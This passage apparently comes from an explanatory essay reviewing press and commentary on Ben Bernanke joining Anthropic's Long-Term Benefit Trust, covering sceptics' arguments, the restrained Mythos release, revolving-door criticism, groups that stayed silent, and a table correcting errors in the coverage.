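Sceptics recalled how quickly OpenAI's board gave way in 2023. TMTPost's *The Architect of Panic Joins the Age of AI* argued that technology companies recruit former judges, diplomats and central bankers to create "an aura of sovereign responsibility" before governments regulate them. It pointed out that the Trust is not a public agency, so in a crisis the people involved in governing a private company would decide what to do, and the public would have no say.

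TMTPost was right about that, but the objection would apply to any trustee, however active. A private overseer can still prevent a harmful decision. The criticism is a good argument for public regulation of AI, but it has little bearing on whether Bernanke will make a difference.

字母榜 argued that Anthropic needed Bernanke because he understood how trouble spreads, not as an economist for show. It said AI could set off a chain reaction like the one that follows a bank failure if job losses at one company reduced spending elsewhere. It also compared the Trust to the insurance company in the Chinese comedy *Hello Mr. Billionaire*, whose representative follows the hero around and monitors how he spends a fortune.

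The trustees do not supervise Anthropic nearly that closely. 字母榜 gave a good reason for the company to want Bernanke's advice but did not explain what would happen if the company disliked it.

The Next Web proposed to settle the question by watching which models Anthropic ships. That is difficult because more than one party may influence a release. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos in April, three months before Bernanke joined. Bloomberg reported that Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News at the time that the company had agreed to hold the model back until officials "figured everything out". The Financial Times separately credited the trustees with encouraging a limited release.

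The caution over Mythos therefore had at least three possible sources, including Anthropic's own managers. If the company holds back another model, outsiders will find it just as hard to tell whether Bernanke influenced the decision. A release would not prove that he was powerless, because he might have thought the model was safe. A disagreement disclosed by the trustees or the company, together with what the company did next, would be stronger evidence.

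### The revolving door

When Bernanke took jobs at Citadel and Pimco in 2015, The Week wrote that he had "officially entered the revolving door" between government and business. It noted that Alan Greenspan, his predecessor at the Fed, had also gone to Pimco. Fortune reported that Bernanke told the New York Times he knew how badly the public viewed such moves and had therefore chosen Citadel over offers from banks and lobbying firms.

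The main reports on his appointment to the Trust did not repeat the accusation or suggest that Anthropic was rewarding a man whom many people blame for the 2008 crisis. Reuters, Quartz and The Next Web all wrote that he had guided the Fed through the crisis, and none mentioned that he had failed to see it coming.

Bernanke's appointment does not fit well with the usual complaints about the revolving door, which are that officials go easy on companies that may later hire them, or sell their contacts once they leave. He had left the Fed more than 12 years earlier, and Anthropic did not exist while he ran the Fed. His mistakes before 2008 are a fair reason to question his judgment, but a part-time post with no shares seems unlikely to be a reward for them. Anthropic could make this easier to judge by publishing his fee.

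The Week's complaint about the wealthy circles around the Fed still partly applies to Anthropic's trustees, who come from think tanks, elite universities and a large charity. None of them represents the workers whose jobs AI may change.

### Who said little

Labour groups, economists and AI safety researchers said little about the appointment in July 2026, though labour groups might have been expected to make that point. Singh quoted only Bernanke, and Quartz quoted only Bernanke, Daniela Amodei and Neil Buddy Shah.

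The silence of labour groups is the most surprising, because Anthropic presented Bernanke partly as someone who would help it understand AI's effects on workers. A union could have asked why the trustees wanted an economist for this but nobody who bargains for workers. Economists had less to respond to, since the announcement contained no new research or forecast.

Safety researchers could have made the obvious complaint that the Trust still had an empty seat and no specialist in their field. Mowshowitz made it in late October, when the prospectus gave critics much more to read. Few people comment on the appointment of a company's overseers, so the silence in July is poor evidence that these groups approved.

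### Errors in the coverage

| Mistake | Correction |
|---|---|
| The Trust can name only some of the directors (The Next Web) | It had the right to choose four of the seven, which is a majority |
| Bernanke joined Anthropic's board | He is a trustee, and trustees are not directors |
| Bernanke has the power to appoint and remove directors (华尔街见闻) | The trustees do this together, and he has one vote among them |
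| The Trust holds no equity (TMTPost) | The trustees own no shares, but the Trust holds the special stock that elects directors |
| Amodei brought Bernanke in (字母榜) | The existing trustees chose him, in consultation with the company |

字母榜 also printed a photograph of Dario Amodei below a statement that it credited only to "Amodei". His sister Daniela had made the statement.

The mistake about "some directors" was probably innocent. In 2023, Anthropic described the Trust as choosing "a portion of our Board that will grow over time" and eventually become a majority. The July 2026 announcement gave no number. A journalist who relied on those two pages could easily have missed Anthropic's April statement that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. Singh correctly reported that the trustees could appoint and remove most of the board.

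The Next Web used its version to argue that the Trust's power was "real but bounded". That conclusion still holds after the correction, because one of the Trust's four board seats was empty when the article appeared.
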